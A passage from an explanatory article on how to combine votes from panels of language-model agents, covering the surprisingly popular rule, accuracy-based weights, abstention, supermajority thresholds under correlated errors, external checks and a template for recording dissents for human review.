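When people answered 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where predictions were mostly near an even split and so could seldom change the result.

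### Trying the rule on language models

Language models don't seem to benefit in the same way. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five openly available models yes-or-no questions, 25 times each, and had them predict what share of language models would answer yes. Neither the surprisingly popular rule nor weighting by confidence consistently beat a single answer or a majority vote. The models predicted one another's votes better than their confidence predicted whether they were right.

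These tests were too small to rule out modest gains. Three of the sets had 100 questions each, and the fourth had 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. The main text reports that the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right on 80% of those 35, but the appendix contradicts this, reporting large gains from choosing the surprisingly popular answer. Even if the 80% is correct, it shows little, because each model's majority answer was right on only 9% to 29% of these questions, so reversing the majority would have scored 71% to 91%.

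*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses past answers instead of asking for predictions. If one model has usually answered A when another did, the first model's vote for A can be predicted from the second's. With four models on MMLU, the surprisingly popular rule was right on 88.26% of questions, compared with 89.32% for majority voting.

An example from the paper shows why the rule can fail here. Suppose two agents are always right and two guess at random between two options. When both guessers choose the wrong option, the rule picks their answer, because the two reliable agents always agree and the rule discounts predictable votes.

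Ai and colleagues reverse the correction. For each agent, they predict how the others would vote if that agent had given a different answer, then choose the answer whose actual support most exceeds this prediction. This "inverse" rule picks the reliable pair in the example and answered 90.01% of the MMLU questions correctly.

But agents can also agree predictably without being reliable. Suppose the first two agents are copies of one model that make the same random guess, while the other two guess independently. The pattern of agreement is the same as before, so the inverse rule would favour the copies. Without some known answers, no rule can distinguish two experts from two copies that make the same mistakes. Even so, the inverse rule beat majority voting in a test with eight real models from four families.

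### Weighting votes by accuracy

If the developer knows how accurate each agent is and their errors are independent, there is an ideal set of weights. For an agent that is right with probability x on questions with K options, Ai and colleagues derive

weight = ln((K − 1)x / (1 − x)).

With two options, an agent that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2 and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, so one strong agent outvotes five weak ones. With four options, the strong agent outvotes only two weak ones, because independent agents are less likely to agree on the same wrong answer. If the five reviewers who passed the median function are each right 70% of the time, the two objectors would each need to be right more than 89% of the time to win.

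Ai and colleagues also estimated the weights without an answer key, from how often the models agreed. This raised accuracy on MMLU from 89.32% to 90.37%, though the best single model scored 91.02%. The gain was larger, from 17.23% to 24.79%, on questions where at least two of the four models shared a wrong answer. On those questions the right answer can have at most two votes, so majority voting can choose it only by winning a tie. Weights can therefore help break ties, but the results are weak evidence about whether they would help a minority of two against five.

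Correlated errors limit what any weighting can achieve, as Kohli found with nine judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the best correction depends on how many judges share the errors. Discounting agreement between correlated judges helps when most of them fail on the same examples, but when only a small group does, it helps to count a verdict's supporters outside that group. They trained a program to choose between these corrections and simpler rules, using 100 labelled examples from each new dataset. It chose plain majority voting on all eight datasets. A developer should probably use majority voting too, unless test results favour a more elaborate rule.

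### Letting agents abstain

An agent that isn't confident enough can also abstain, which gives its vote a weight of zero. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) proves a jury theorem for agents that learn when to do this. Each agent answers a series of practice questions and is told whether it was right. From this record it computes the probability that it is right more than half the time, and it votes on the final question only if that probability exceeds a threshold. For example, if an agent starts with no opinion about its own accuracy and gets three of five practice questions right, that probability is about 65%. The agent would vote if the threshold were 50% but abstain at 75%.

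If agent i is right with probability p_i and votes with probability q_i, and there are T questions including the final one, the theorem guarantees that the majority is right with probability at least

1 − exp(−(Σ (2p_i − 1)q_i)² / (2 Σ ((T − 1)(2p_i − 1)² + 4))).

The guaranteed success rate approaches 100% as the number of competent agents grows, but it is very low for a small panel. For seven agents that are each right 70% of the time and always vote after nine practice questions, the formula guarantees a success rate of only 10%, while their actual rate is 87%. It would take about 157 such agents to guarantee 90%.

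Karge tested the theorem in simulations, not on language models, and it assumes that agents err independently and that each agent's accuracy is fixed. Screening with practice questions can remove an agent that is usually wrong, but not five usually reliable reviewers that all miss an unusual rounding error. To avoid that kind of mistake, the agents would have to recognize which questions they are likely to get wrong, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models' stated confidence was a poor guide to this.

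### Requiring more than a majority

A developer can also protect a minority by raising the number of votes needed to pass a function. The right number depends on how much worse it is to pass a faulty function than to reject a sound one. The reviewers described earlier pass 90% of sound functions and catch 60% of faulty ones. If they vote five to two to pass a function, there is a 62% chance that it is sound. If they vote six to one, the chance is 96%. Five votes are enough if both mistakes are equally bad. If passing a faulty function is nine times as bad, the chance that the function is sound has to exceed 90%, so the panel should require six votes.

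Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested this on 174,384 votes from 28 models that checked facts, math solutions, programs and answers about common misconceptions. They chose thresholds using half of the items and measured the losses on the other half, under several assumptions about how serious each of the two mistakes is. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Setting the threshold by seriousness, as if errors were independent, reduced the loss to 52.50, and also accounting for correlation reduced it to 50.77.

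Most of the benefit therefore came from considering the costs, which is also the easier step. Correlation still changed the best threshold in 40.9% of cases. Correlation doesn't always make a stricter rule better, because agents that share a mistake can vote unanimously.

Suppose that each reviewer independently passes 80% of sound functions. One faulty function in ten contains a bug that every reviewer misses, and each reviewer independently passes 20% of the other faulty ones. Sound and faulty functions are equally common. The probability that a passed function is sound is then:

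| Vote to pass | Probability that the function is sound |
|---|---|
| 7–0 | 68% |
| 6–1 | 99.9% |
| 5–2 | 98.6% |
| 4–3 | 82% |

Here a unanimous vote is the least trustworthy, because nearly all the faulty functions that get seven votes have the bug that everyone misses. A lone objection is evidence that the function doesn't have that bug. The numbers are invented and extreme, but Li and Hai show that the same reversal can happen whenever errors on bad cases are more correlated than errors on good ones. Requiring all seven votes would then reject many sound functions and still pass the worst bugs.

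### Checks that don't depend on another model's opinion

Judges, weights and thresholds all rely on model outputs, and different models share tendencies as well as knowledge. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models random strings of characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, with scores as high as 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

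Running the objectors' example avoids this problem. Shu distinguishes three ways to use the result: replacing one agent's vote, adding a vote or overriding the panel. Replacing or adding one vote could not reverse the five-to-two decision, so a confirmed failure has to override the panel.

A program can check many other answers. Eleven of the 39 votes that Minority Sentinel rightly overturned were on school math problems, where a calculator could have checked the disputed step instead of a trained classifier.

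For factual questions, the closest equivalent is looking up a source. This is a weaker check, because a model or a person still has to interpret the text, and the source can be wrong. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) compared claims with evidence from PubMed, Google and Wikipedia. Models were most confident in their verdicts when all three sources agreed and least confident when none did. The paper recommends reporting the result for each source, so readers can see, for instance, that Google supports a claim and Wikipedia doesn't. Sources that repeat the same original report should count as one.

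Outside checks can only select from the answers they are given, so they are most useful when an agent on the panel has proposed the right one. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using models' ability to predict agreement to decide which questions to check. If models are likely to share a mistake on a question, the system could run a search or a test, or refer the question to a person, even if the panel is unanimous.

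### Recording a dissent

When no quick check is available, the developer can follow the majority for now and record the dissent for a person to review. A person reviewing all 686 splits in He and colleagues' experiment would have read about four for every correct minority found. A person reading only the 164 splits where the GPT-4o judge sided with the minority would have found 70, or one in every 2.3. A judge too unreliable to make the decision can therefore still help choose what a person reads. Its mistakes would waste some of the reviewer's time but wouldn't change an answer.

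The reviewer needs more than the vote count. The record should contain the dissenting answer, the reasons for it and what would show it to be right. It should also identify the first step on which the two sides disagree, since Yang and colleagues found it useful to judge that step alone. For the median function, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Passed, 5–2 |
| Dissenting answer | Faulty |
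| First point of disagreement | Both sides agree that the function should average the two middle numbers. The majority thinks it does; the dissenters think it rounds the average down. |
| Evidence | For the list 1, 2, the function returns 1. |
| What would show the dissent right | Running that input returns 1, and the specification requires 1.5. |
| What would show it wrong | The input returns 1.5, or the specification asks for rounding down. |
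| Majority's reply | None of the five addressed this input. |
| Changes of answer | None; both dissenters objected in the blind round. |

The software can start this record from the stored blind answers and update it after any debate. If a dissenter adopts the majority answer, the software should add the reason to the record. A reason such as "the specification requires rounding down" would resolve this objection, but "most reviewers found the function sound" would leave it open.

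Some dissents can't be tested right away. An agent that disagrees with a forecast can name the event and date that would settle it, and one that disputes a diagnosis can name the test result it expects. If an agent can't say what would show it to be right, that should go in the record, and the reviewer can give the dissent a lower priority.

Someone also has to record whether each dissent proved right or wrong. These records show which agents' objections deserve more weight. Over time, the developer can also use the panel's own disagreements, with their known outcomes, to test a rule for overturning majorities before relying on it.
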